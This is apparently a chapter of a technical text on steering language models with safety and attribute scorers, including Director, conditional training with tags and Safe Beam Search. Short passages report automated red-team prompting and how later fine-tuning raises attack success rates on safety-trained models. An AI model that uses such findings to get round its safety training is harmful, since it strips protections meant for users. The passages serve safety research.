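On the test set, Qwen alone gave a score of at least 1 to 89.4% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. The small classifier did so for 77.5%, and the combination for 95.4%. Both scorers missed 4.6% of these texts, compared with the 2.4% expected if their errors were independent, so some texts are hard for both. The combination was weaker on serious cases, giving a score of 3 or higher to only 75% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored that high. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which can also be wrong.

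Keeping the higher score also keeps every false alarm from either scorer. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the combination flags too many texts whose true score is 0. The following example illustrates the size of the trade-off, using measured recall figures and assumed values for the rest. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 texts are unsafe, Qwen wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, and the small classifier wrongly flags 5%. If these false alarms are independent, the combination flags 14.5% of harmless texts.

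| Scorer | Unsafe texts caught | Unsafe texts missed | Harmless texts flagged (assumed rates) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 8,940 | 1,060 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Small classifier alone | 7,748 | 2,252 | 4,500 | 63% |
| Higher of the two | 9,536 | 464 | 13,050 | 42% |

Adding the small classifier to Qwen catches 596 more unsafe texts but also flags 4,050 more harmless ones, nearly seven for each additional unsafe text caught. If only 1% of the texts were unsafe, that ratio would be about 75 to one. The actual number of additional harmless texts flagged is lower if the two scorers tend to flag the same harmless texts, which is likely given that they miss some of the same unsafe ones.

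Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged text. Maini and colleagues rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 instead of deleting them, so a harmless text flagged by mistake was often just rewritten unnecessarily. Such mistakes do more damage when the scores decide which texts get a harmfulness tag, because the model then learns to associate harmless subjects with harm.

### Labels that penalise a dialect

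False alarms do more damage when they fall mainly on one group. In 2019, Sap and colleagues studied two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, and found that tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". Classifiers trained on the tweets reproduced the pattern. One flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. Perspective, a public toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect.

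The problem did not show in the overall accuracy figures. The classifier that wrongly flagged 46.3% was 94.3% accurate on tweets in African American English and only 87.5% accurate on the others. Its accuracy on the dialect tweets was high despite the false alarms because nearly all of those tweets in the test data were labelled "offensive", and the classifier predicted that label correctly. Some of those labels were probably wrong, in which case the real rate of false alarms was higher.

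To find out how far the raters were responsible, Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets. When told nothing about dialect, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions named the dialect and asked workers to consider it, the figure fell to 33.1%. Raters' attitudes may also contribute, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found only a weak correlation (0.09) between raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs and their tendency to call posts in the dialect racist.

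The bias extended beyond those two datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. It also persists in newer automated filters that developers use to clean pretraining data. In 2025 Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

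The evidence on scorers for helpfulness is more mixed. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American English. The models picked the better answer about four percentage points less often in the dialect, and they scored mainstream replies higher even when the request was in the dialect. But machine translation can produce unnatural text, and the models may have penalised that. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear preference. However, those texts were mostly tweets without a request, which reward models don't normally score.

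### How the bias reaches everything the model writes

A biased classifier affects every word choice in a steered model, whereas in a moderation system it removes some posts and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a dialect word and its mainstream equivalent, and the scorer wrongly rates their chances of leading to inoffensive text at 0.5 and 0.9. The dialect word's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.36 at γ = 1, to 0.24 at γ = 2 and to 0.05 at γ = 5. Writing the mainstream word also makes further mainstream English more likely, so the effect builds up even where the scorer is neutral.

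Xu and colleagues measured this with GPT-2 and GeDi, the early steering system that uses a smaller model as its scorer. They compared the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English with its perplexity on mainstream versions of the same tweets. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the dialect. As they raised the control strength, the ratio grew to almost 400, and the model became nearly unable to predict ordinary sentences in the dialect.

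This also affects how the model responds to people who write in the dialect. Xu and colleagues had GeDi and plain GPT-2 continue the first halves of tweets, and asked crowd workers to compare the results. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often for tweets in African American English as for those in mainstream English.

A scorer can also rate harmless text as toxic because it mentions minorities. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state, roughly doubled perplexity on harmless mainstream tweets but raised it 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

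Changing the method of control doesn't remove the bias. Xu and colleagues also tried retraining GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and picking the least toxic of ten finished drafts, and both did worse on prompts in the dialect. They blame the labels that all these methods share, and suggest better rater instructions and labelling schemes, which would make the data more expensive. An operator who uses someone else's scorer can't relabel its training data, but can test the scorer on harmless text in several dialects and compare how often it wrongly flags each one before choosing a value for γ.

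## Adding a second output that scores every candidate word

Labeled data can train either a separate classifier or a scorer built into the language model. A separate classifier such as FUDGE needs its own memory and has to read every candidate word as new input. With a built-in scorer, a single run of the model produces both a probability and an attribute score for every token in the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues built such a model, Director, at Meta in 2022. Stutz, Marino and colleagues (2026) used the same idea with a more general kind of score in *Conditional Attribute Estimation with Autoregressive Sequence Models*.

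### How Director works

Director starts from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot with 400 million weights, trained on Reddit conversations. Director's shared core converts the conversation and the reply so far into an internal state of 1,024 numbers, which two output heads take as input.

The language head is the usual one. It holds a table of weights with one row per token, multiplies each row by the internal state to get a logit, and applies a softmax. The classifier head has a table of the same shape, so it also produces one raw number per token, but it passes each number through a sigmoid:

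score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−raw number))

A sigmoid turns each token's raw output into a value between 0 and 1, independently of the other tokens. Under a softmax, the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the total left for the others. Because the sigmoid scores have no such constraint, almost every token can score above 0.9 in a friendly conversation, and almost every token can score low halfway through an insult.

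Director is fast because each candidate word has its own row in the classifier head, so one multiplication scores the whole vocabulary without feeding any candidate into the network. FUDGE has to append each candidate to the text and run its classifier on the result. After "Sam from accounts is a real", it would do this for "idiot", then again for "colleague" and "friend". Arora and colleagues had their version of FUDGE score only the ten most likely tokens at each step. Director can also reuse its work on earlier tokens, since its core reads from left to right.

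Training alternates between two kinds of data. Ordinary conversations train the language head to predict the next token, and labelled texts train the classifier head to predict the label. The total loss is

loss = token-prediction loss + *w* × classification loss

where *w* sets how much the labels matter. (Arora and colleagues write γ for this weight too, but it is fixed during training and separate from the control strength.) Both losses change the shared core. The comments labelled toxic train only the core and the classifier head, so they never serve as examples of what to say next.

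Most labels applied to whole comments, and Arora and colleagues copied each one to every token in the comment. BlenderBot expects a message and a reply, but most of the labelled comments in the safety data stood alone. The researchers tried leaving the message empty, but got better results by using the same comment as both message and reply. The head therefore mainly learned whether a comment was toxic in itself, and learned much less about replies that are offensive only because of the preceding message.

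Director combines the two lists with the steering formula as it generates text, and the operator can change γ without retraining. The best settings for safety were a small training weight (0.1 or 0.2) and strong steering (γ = 5). With the scores used earlier for the message about Sam, γ = 5 would cut the probability of "idiot" from 0.50 to about one in 66,000.

Setting γ to zero switches the classifier head off but doesn't restore the original BlenderBot, because joint training has changed the core. Arora and colleagues saw the language head's perplexity rise slightly in some experiments. They thought the core was too small to do both tasks equally well and that larger models might not have the problem.

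### One label for each position

The classifier head scores every token in the vocabulary, but at each position the training data provides a label only for the token that appears there. Suppose a comment labelled toxic reads "Sam from accounts is a real idiot". At the last position, the comment shows that "idiot" led to a toxic text, but not what "colleague" or "friend" would have led to. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 49,999 of the sigmoid outputs get no label at that position.

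Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe the same difficulty as a huge table with missing entries. Each row is an opening of a text, each column is a possible next token, and each cell should hold the expected score. Most long openings occur only once in the training data, so most rows have only one known cell.

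Because the table is mostly empty, a scorer can easily fill it in badly. It could give every candidate in a row the same score, high for openings from safe comments and low for openings from toxic ones. That would fit the labels perfectly but wouldn't steer the output, because equal scores leave the probabilities unchanged. It could also give each token a fixed score regardless of the opening, which amounts to a list of bad words. In practice, training on many openings produces a scorer somewhere between these extremes, but the labels alone don't rule out either one.

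Arora and colleagues address this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the scores of all unlabelled tokens towards 0.5. A token's score then moves away from 0.5 only if labelled examples push it, or if the token resembles others that they have pushed. In the safety test, this raised the share of replies that passed from 90.3% to 93.3%. In a test on contradictions, the figure rose from 92.1% to 94.2%, but there was no clear gain in a test on repetition.

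At high γ, a token's distance from the middle score of 0.5 matters a lot. With γ = 5, a token scored 0.95 gains a factor of about 25 over one left at 0.5, so the remedy favours words that were common in the safe training texts. This bias doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary conversation in the tests.

Troshin and colleagues use a different default score. Their scorer first scores the text so far, then adds a correction for each candidate. During training, they pick a random token at each position and push its correction towards zero. If the scorer has no information about a candidate, that candidate's score therefore defaults to the score of the text so far. If it has no information about any of them, they all get the same score and the language model's choice stays the same. Leaving out this training step made the steered text slightly less fluent and barely changed its toxicity.

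### The safety test

The toxic comments in the safety test came from Wikipedia discussions, and a classifier judged each system's replies. Without added controls, BlenderBot tends to answer abuse with abuse, as people on Reddit do. To check that the systems could still hold a normal conversation, Arora and colleagues also had them reply to friendly messages and measured generation F1, the word overlap between the system's reply and a person's reply to the same message. F1 scores are always low because a message can have many good replies.

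| System | Share of replies judged safe | Generation F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Best of several finished replies | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| Director, unlabelled scores pulled to 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.286 |
| Director, language model frozen | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.523 |

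The evaluation classifier was trained on the same collections of labelled comments as Director's classifier head, so the two may make the same mistakes. The system that picked the best of several finished replies had a bigger advantage, because it used the evaluation classifier itself to pick them, but it still did much worse than Director.

Human raters are a better check than the classifier. They compared Director's reply with plain BlenderBot's for 150 of the toxic comments, and judged 107 of Director's replies safe (71%), against 54 of BlenderBot's (36%). The raters were much stricter than the classifier about both systems, but they found an improvement of about the same size. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and BlenderBot's 17 times, with 66 ties.

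Director's replies are often conciliatory and rather generic, such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues concede that some of these replies are less connected to the comment than BlenderBot's abusive ones, though a less connected reply may be a reasonable way to answer abuse. Generation F1 wouldn't reflect this difference, since it is measured on friendly conversations.

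FUDGE took more than six times as long as Director. Smaller differences in the table are less informative. The frozen version has the same architecture as the ordinary Director but took 0.523 seconds instead of 0.316, so something other than the extra head, perhaps the length of the replies, must affect the figures. In the contradiction test, Director was slightly faster than the plain model.

In a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model, adding the second output raised the share of safe responses from 56.1% to 86.2%, compared with 59.8% for FUDGE. Without either method, the larger model was slightly less safe than the smaller one.

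### How much of the gain came from steering

In the frozen version, only the classifier head learned from the labels, so any change in the output must come from the scores. The frozen version's share of safe responses was 17 points higher than plain BlenderBot's but 13 points lower than the jointly trained Director's.

This is probably because a frozen core keeps the information it needs to predict words, and a single linear layer can't extract much else. In early experiments, adding layers to the classifier head improved classification but took more memory and time. How much freezing hurts classification also depends on the attribute. On contradictions, the frozen version reached 91.4%, close to the 92.1% from joint training.

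Joint training changes the core, so it is partly a form of retraining. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, tested how far retraining can go by itself. It kept the architecture of BlenderBot and changed only the loss. For each token in a toxic example, the method draws an alternative from the model's most likely tokens and trains the model to rank it above the original token. The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and a second round of training uses these labels too.

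After both rounds, 99.9% of the retrained model's replies passed the safety classifier, compared with 95.2% of Director's. The same classifier had labelled the replies used for training, which inflates the result, but a check with Perspective, the public toxicity scorer, also supported it. After one round, without this advantage, the retrained model reached 94.5%, about the same as Director. Adolphs and colleagues also criticised Director because developers have to change a model's architecture to use it, which is inconvenient with existing models and software.

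A cut-down Director in the same paper has no separate table of weights for the classifier head. It multiplies the language head's logits by one learned number, adds another, and applies the sigmoid. This version adds two parameters to a 400-million-parameter model and reached 94.4%.

In this version, a token's probability and its attribute score both rise with the same logit, provided the learned multiplier is positive. Multiplying them can widen or narrow the gaps between tokens but can't change their ranking at any step, whatever the value of γ. The scores can therefore have contributed little, and most of the improvement must come from training, which lowered the logits of toxic tokens.

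The full Director has independent scores and can reorder tokens. Arora and colleagues found that raising γ made its replies safer, and that a low training weight combined with a high γ worked best, so the scores do contribute. But if a developer adds a classifier head, trains everything together and measures a large gain, some of that gain may come from the training rather than the adjustable scores. Comparing the trained model at γ = 0 with the original would show how much the training contributed.

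For an attribute that should always be absent, the retrained model is also simpler to run, but how strongly it avoids the attribute is fixed in training. Adolphs and colleagues can adjust how much the bad examples count only by training the model again.

### Contradictions, repetition and satisfaction

Toxicity is a fairly easy attribute for this design because it usually comes from a few words, whereas contradiction depends on how a reply relates to something said earlier. Arora and colleagues used an existing set of conversations in which people had marked contradictory replies. Plain BlenderBot's replies passed a contradiction classifier 77.0% of the time, compared with 88.0% for FUDGE and 92.1% for Director, and Director lost no generation F1. The gap between FUDGE and Director is smaller here than on safety, which suggests that FUDGE's poor safety result doesn't reflect a general weakness.

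Training a model to avoid repetition needs no human labels, because a program can detect repeated phrases. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium continue news texts and used a program to mark every token that belonged to a repeated phrase. One of the plain model's continuations was a single headline repeated until it ran out of space. The best version of Director reduced the average number of repeated three-word sequences per text from 15.0 to 1.5. Some of this reduction came from its texts being shorter, at an average of 30 tokens instead of 51, but Director also repeated itself much less at a fixed length. A rule that forbids repeating any three-word sequence did about as well on the overall measure, though the model sometimes still repeated a sentence in slightly different words.

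The nearest test to helpfulness comes from Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowd workers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway, and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. Director then learned from these marks, with two different chatbots of about 3 billion weights as its base. New conversations gave these results:

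| Version | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Best of several replies, chosen by a scorer | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Retrained on better replies that workers wrote | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Director, trained on the marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Director, also trained on corrected searches and sources | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The marks alone improved both chatbots by about five or six percentage points, a much smaller gain than the one for safety. The workers' overall ratings of the conversations didn't rise, going from 3.09 to 3.07 out of 5 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR.

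Many replies were bad for reasons other than word choice. Both chatbots searched the internet before answering, and a worker who wanted hotels in Nassau would mark a reply as bad if the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing. A classifier head can lower the probability of words that often appear in bad replies, but it can't supply a fact that the search missed. The larger improvement in the last row came from training other parts of the system on workers' corrections to the searches and the choice of sources.

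### One score for the text or one for every word

Many newer systems also add a head to a language model, but this head produces a single score for the text so far. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety model, built by the makers of the Qwen language models, that runs beside a chatbot and classifies each token as it appears. It has one head for the user's prompt and another for the answer, and the surrounding program can interrupt the conversation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) adds a linear layer to a model with 0.8 billion weights to estimate the probability that the answer has become unsafe.

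HaloGuard's internal state has 1,024 numbers, the same as BlenderBot's, but its head has only two rows of weights, one for safe and one for unsafe. Director's classifier head has a row for every token in the vocabulary, or about 51 million weights for a vocabulary of 50,000. Single-score heads stay small even on large models. The safety head in *SafeSpec* (2026) has two layers and about 33 million weights, less than 0.05% of the model's 70 billion.

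A single score can be used to stop a bad answer, but to choose a better word, a program has to append each candidate to the text and score the result, as FUDGE does. With 20 candidates, that means processing 20 extra tokens for every token written. Director adds a second output that scores all the candidates in one pass.

Troshin and colleagues showed that the faster design has a mathematical limit. A linear head that takes *d* numbers as input can produce only *d* independent patterns of scores across the vocabulary, however large the vocabulary is. This matters, for example, when a model may mention some people but not others, and both groups share the same first and last names. Whether a last name is acceptable then depends entirely on the first name before it. They construct a list of this kind in which every additional name needs a new pattern, so Director's head, which takes 1,024 numbers,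 couldn't represent a list of 2,000 names exactly. A scorer that takes each candidate word as input doesn't have this limit.

The limit seems harmless for common attributes. Troshin and colleagues found that fewer than 256 patterns were enough to fit either a large set of comments labelled for toxicity or a large set of product reviews with a small error. They then trained a one-pass scorer to imitate one that reads candidates one at a time. The one-pass scorer matched the slower one's balance of toxicity and fluency when steering GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, and it was slightly better on positive sentiment. Both scorers ran beside an unchanged language model, so the comparison reflects the form of the head and not the effects of joint training. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, also lists a later scorer, FaRMA, that rates all candidates in one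 pass.

A compromise is to run the large network once and a very small one for each candidate. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) uses a classifier that takes as input the language model's internal state and the candidate word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model). This classifier can combine the text and the candidate in more complex ways than a linear head can, and it only has to run on shortlisted candidates.

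### Conditional Attribute Transformers

Stutz and colleagues' 2026 model, the Conditional Attribute Transformer, estimates two quantities together, which the rules of probability combine into one:

P(token, attribute | text so far) = P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token)

The first factor is the ordinary next-token probability. An added part of the network, the attribute block, estimates the second factor for each possible next token. Director's heads supply the same two factors, but Director was built for yes-or-no labels, while the attribute here can have several values, such as the number of stars in a review. The user doesn't need to add a tag or an instruction to the input to get the estimates.

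The training loss combines the error in predicting tokens with the error in predicting the attribute, and a weight λ balances the two, as Director's training weight does. If λ is too low, the network learns little about the attribute, and if it is too high, the network may get worse at predicting tokens.

Without such a block, a developer could estimate the second factor by sampling. The program would append a candidate, let the model finish the text many times, and count how many results had the attribute. With 20 candidates and 100 continuations of each, the model would have to write 2,000 texts before the program could choose one word. Stutz and colleagues report that their estimates are orders of magnitude faster than sampling, because they all come from the same pass that predicts the next token.

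The program steers by combining each token's probability with its attribute estimate, considering only tokens whose ordinary probability is above a floor. The floor excludes words that don't fit the sentence. It also excludes the least reliable estimates, because tokens that rarely follow a certain kind of text have few labels in that context. With a floor of 0.05, at most 20 tokens can qualify. When the model is almost certain of the next token, only that token qualifies, so steering has no effect.

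*SyRuP* (2026) uses an added head to make a model follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) more closely. It instead limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. This always leaves some room for steering, but when one token has nearly all the probability, the fixed number also includes tokens that make little sense.

### The link to reinforcement learning

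In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives rewards, and it often learns a value function to estimate how much reward is still to come. Text generation fits this description if we treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the attribute of the finished text as a reward that arrives at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual way to add a value function to a language model. A value head, often built on the same core as the language head, outputs a single number instead of a long list of logits.

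That number rates the situation, while the attribute block rates each action the model could take in it. Researchers call a function that rates actions this way an action-value function, or Q-function. The value of a situation is the average of its action values, weighted by how likely the model is to take each action. In the message about Sam, this average was 0.51. "Idiot" scored 0.10, which is 0.41 lower, and this difference measures how much the word reduces the chance of an inoffensive message.

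The same method works for any property that a program can measure in finished text. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to estimate, at every token, how much of an answer is still to come, and uses the estimates to control length. No one has to label the training data, because the correct value at each token can be computed from the finished answer.

Stutz and colleagues also use the action values to trace a rating back to particular words and to estimate how a different word would have changed it. Suppose a review says a meal was "not good". Just before "not", the model computes, in a single pass, expected ratings for "not" and for any other word that could have stood there, such as "very". Replacing "not" with "very" should raise the expected rating sharply, and the size of the increase shows how much the rating depended on that word. A list of good and bad words would not capture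 this difference, because "good" counts as praise in both versions.

The estimate for "very" averages over all the ways the review might continue, so it isn't the rating of the same review with one word changed. The estimates also reflect associations in the training data. A word such as "refund" may predict one star because unhappy customers use it, but leaving the word out wouldn't make the customer happier.

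### Steering reviews towards one or five stars

In the steering test, the new model had to write reviews that matched a chosen star rating. Its accuracy was 0.64 for one-star reviews and 0.77 for five-star reviews, compared with 0.58 and 0.65 for a version of Director that Stutz and colleagues had extended for the task. Both models were more accurate at five stars, where the new model led by 12 points, compared with 6 at one star.

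The new model's steered reviews had a perplexity of about 44 to 46, compared with about 19 to 20 for the original Director, which steered less accurately. Since stronger steering usually makes text less fluent, some of the new model's lead may come from steering more strongly rather than from better estimates. Comparing the two at equal perplexity, by weakening the new model's steering or strengthening the original's, would settle this.

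In small models, joint training on the attribute made next-token prediction worse, as it had for Director at 400 million weights, but at one billion weights it made next-token prediction better. This result goes beyond Arora and colleagues' guess in 2022 that a larger core would have room for both tasks. One explanation is that predicting a review's final rating forces the network to keep track of the whole text, which next-token prediction rewards only weakly. But a billion weights is very small for a language model in 2026, and the result doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a model that people use every day.

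Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their steering is greedy. The program picks the token that looks best at each step and never compares whole sequences. The attribute estimates do look ahead, but they assume that the rest of the text will be generated without steering, when the program will in fact steer every later word too. Suppose 60% of reviews with one opening end in five stars, compared with 50% for another, but the second opening soon reaches a point where a single well-chosen word would raise the chance to 90%. If both openings are equally likely under the language model, greedy steering picks the first. To find the second, the program would have to try several continuations of each opening before choosing one, which would lose some of the speed that made a built-in scorer attractive.

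## Teaching the model tags for good and bad text

In conditional training, a developer scores the training text, puts a tag in front of each sentence to mark it as good or bad, and trains an ordinary language model on the result. The operator then asks for good text by starting the model off with the good tag. Unlike Director, this method doesn't need a second output head or a program that combines two lists of numbers at every step. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used it to reduce the average toxicity of a small model's output more than tenfold. Their experiment led Dearnaley to propose tags for many separate behaviours.

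### How conditional training works

Korbak and colleagues split each training document into sentences, or into lines if it was code. They scored each one automatically, then put a "good" tag in front of those that passed a cutoff and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. Both tags were new tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model then trained as usual, learning to predict every token, including the tags.

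The model still learns from the bad sentences, which may contain facts and vocabulary it needs, but it learns to expect them after a bad tag. Earlier researchers often put a single tag at the start of a document. Korbak and colleagues got much better results by tagging each sentence, presumably because a document with a bad overall score still contains many harmless sentences.

To generate a text, the program gave the model the token that marks a new document, followed by the good tag. For prose, it then set the probability of both tags to zero, so only the first sentence had a tag. For code, it blocked only the bad tag, so the model could write a new good tag before each line. The program deleted these tags afterwards.

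Blocking both tags weakens the control after the first sentence, because the model then has to write untagged sentences. In training, the researchers left only a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. Those sentences were good and bad in the usual proportions, so from the second sentence on, the output stays clean only because one clean sentence tends to follow another. That was enough in the tests, where texts had at most 128 tokens, but it might not be enough in a long conversation.

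### Five uses for the same scores

The models had 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and Korbak and colleagues trained them on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as names and phone numbers, and to write Python code that followed PEP 8, a style guide for the language. Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, scored the text for offensiveness, and a program counted violations in the other two tasks.

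For each task, the researchers compared an ordinary model with five others that used the scores in different ways:

| Method | What happens to low-scoring text in training |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model trains on it as usual, after a bad tag |
| Filtering | The developer discards documents with a low average score and repeats the others |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to give its tokens a low probability |
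| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less than high-scoring text |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below what a value head predicted |

Each finished model wrote 4,096 texts, which were rated by the same scorers that had rated the training data. To measure general ability, the researchers calculated how far each small model's probabilities diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on texts that GPT-3 had written. This measure is rough because it favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3.

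The ordinary model's texts had an average toxicity of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for conditional training. Toxicity was still falling when training ended. Conditional training was also the only method that no other method beat on both the scores and general ability in any of the three tasks. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closest to the ordinary model after further training on a set of language-understanding tasks. Its texts were slightly less varied.

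Because Detoxify both labelled the data and scored the results, the thirteenfold fall shows mainly that the model learned to write text that Detoxify rates as less toxic. If Detoxify wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect will score better.

### Where other methods did better

Filtering produced the code with the fewest style violations. It was also the only method that matched the ordinary model at solving programming problems when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better on these problems than filtering or either of the weighted methods. Yet by the GPT-3 measure, filtering damaged the code model most, which is a good reason not to rely on that measure alone.

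Unlikelihood training did best against deliberate attacks on the toxicity task. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts likely to get an offensive continuation. Over ten rounds, it used the most successful prompts so far as examples for writing new ones. The model from unlikelihood training resisted these prompts far better than the other models did, but it had also become very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage, so its resistance may be partly due to general damage. It was the least resistant of all the models on the personal information task.

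After ten rounds of attacks, the model trained with conditional training still produced up to ten times less unwanted text than the ordinary model. But the attacks kept getting more effective against every method, with no sign of levelling off, so a determined user can still get bad text despite the good tag.

### Tags from the start or added later

The researchers also switched ordinary models to tagged text after 50% or 90% of training. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 for the model trained with tags throughout, 0.0018 for the one that had them for the second half, and 0.0023 for the one that had them for the last tenth. After ten rounds of attacks, the model with tags throughout leaked as much as a model with late tags did after one.

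Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. Part of the gap arose because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, a third of the shorter run. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences. The researchers tried it but dropped it because their version did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On the other hand, even the shorter run, which covered the last tenth of training, gave fine-tuning more than its usual share of less than 2% of the total.

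### The strict cutoff and "bad" mode

A sentence got the good tag only if Detoxify scored its probability of being toxic below about 0.00056. The researchers later explained that only the safest 5% of sentences passed, and the rest got the bad tag. Filtering was less strict. It kept the best quarter of the documents, and the model trained on them four times.

With so strict a cutoff, the two tags have very unequal effects. By Bayes' rule, for a perfectly trained model,

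P(sentence | good tag) = P(sentence) × P(good tag | sentence) / 0.05

P(sentence | bad tag) = P(sentence) × P(bad tag | sentence) / 0.95

The good tag can make a very safe sentence up to 20 times as likely, but the bad tag can make a sentence at most 1.05 times as likely, because most text already has it. Text generated with the bad tag should therefore read much like the ordinary web. When the researchers tried it, the model tended to write toxic text, though not always. They had not systematically compared the model's capabilities under the two tags.

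Readers had the same worry about released models as Dearnaley's readers, and suggested deleting the bad tag before release. The researchers added that a developer could also block the matching direction in the model's internal state. But with this cutoff, neither step would help much, because the model already writes something close to ordinary web text without a tag.

The cutoff also limits the operator to two settings, and changing it means tagging the data again and retraining the model. For personal information and code style, the cutoff was zero, so one violation was enough for a bad tag.

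### A warning tag inside unsafe text

Maini and colleagues used a tag as a warning that a program can read anywhere in the text. They inserted a special token at random positions in passages that their classifiers had flagged as unsafe, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. They never put it in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the best protection.

Korbak's tags appear only at the start of a sentence, so that is the only place where the model expects them. A tag that can turn up anywhere has a meaningful probability after every token. Maini and colleagues used this probability in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. In an ordinary beam search, the program works on several versions of a text at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the extended versions with the highest total probability. Safe Beam Search adds a check before the program chooses:

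1. Extend each version of the text with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. Run the model on each extended version and read the probability that the warning tag comes next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the versions with the highest ordinary probability.

In this invented example, the text so far is again "Sam from accounts is a real". The search keeps only one version at a time and considers four next words.

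| Candidate | Ordinary probability | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.45 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| colleague | 0.25 | 0.004 | Chosen |
| friend | 0.20 | 0.002 | Passes the check but is less probable |
| nuisance | 0.10 | 0.012 | Discarded |

"Friend" has the lowest tag probability but still ranks below "colleague", because tag probability only determines which half of the candidates is discarded. In the steering formula, every difference between scores affects the result, and γ sets how strongly.

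In training, the tag could appear anywhere in an unsafe passage, including well before the harmful part. The probability that the tag is the next token therefore estimates how likely the whole passage is to turn out unsafe, which is what steering requires.

Since the search uses only the order of the tag probabilities, it doesn't matter if they are all too high or too low. But the search always discards half the candidates, even when all of them are harmless. After "The capital of France is", a meaningless difference in tag probability could eliminate "Paris". If all the candidates are harmful, half still pass. Searching with more versions at once reduces both risks, though each candidate requires an extra run of the model. The procedure has no γ, so the closest equivalent to a strength setting is the share of candidates to discard.

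### How well the warning tag worked

The models had 1.7 billion weights. Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. They measured it straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further training on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests, and here it also included training in refusal.

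| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After training on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, the three versions look almost equally safe. The difference appears when someone trains the model further for an innocent purpose, as many companies do with open models. The ordinary model then loses nearly all the protection that instruction tuning gave it. Maini and colleagues call the loss marginal for their own models, but without the search the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. (The 23.0% comes from their charts. Their text gives 20.0% for the same model, the figure used earlier.)

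The main result is a fall from 38.8% to about 8%. The change in training accounted for 15.8 points of this and the search for the other 14.7, so an operator who uses the model with ordinary decoding gets only the reduction from training.

The model also has to keep using the tag in the same way after later training, so Maini and colleagues included tagged examples in the instruction tuning. When they introduced the tag only at that stage, in a model with ordinary pretraining, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%. However, that model also seems to have been pretrained without the rewritten texts and refusals, so the late tag may not explain the whole difference.

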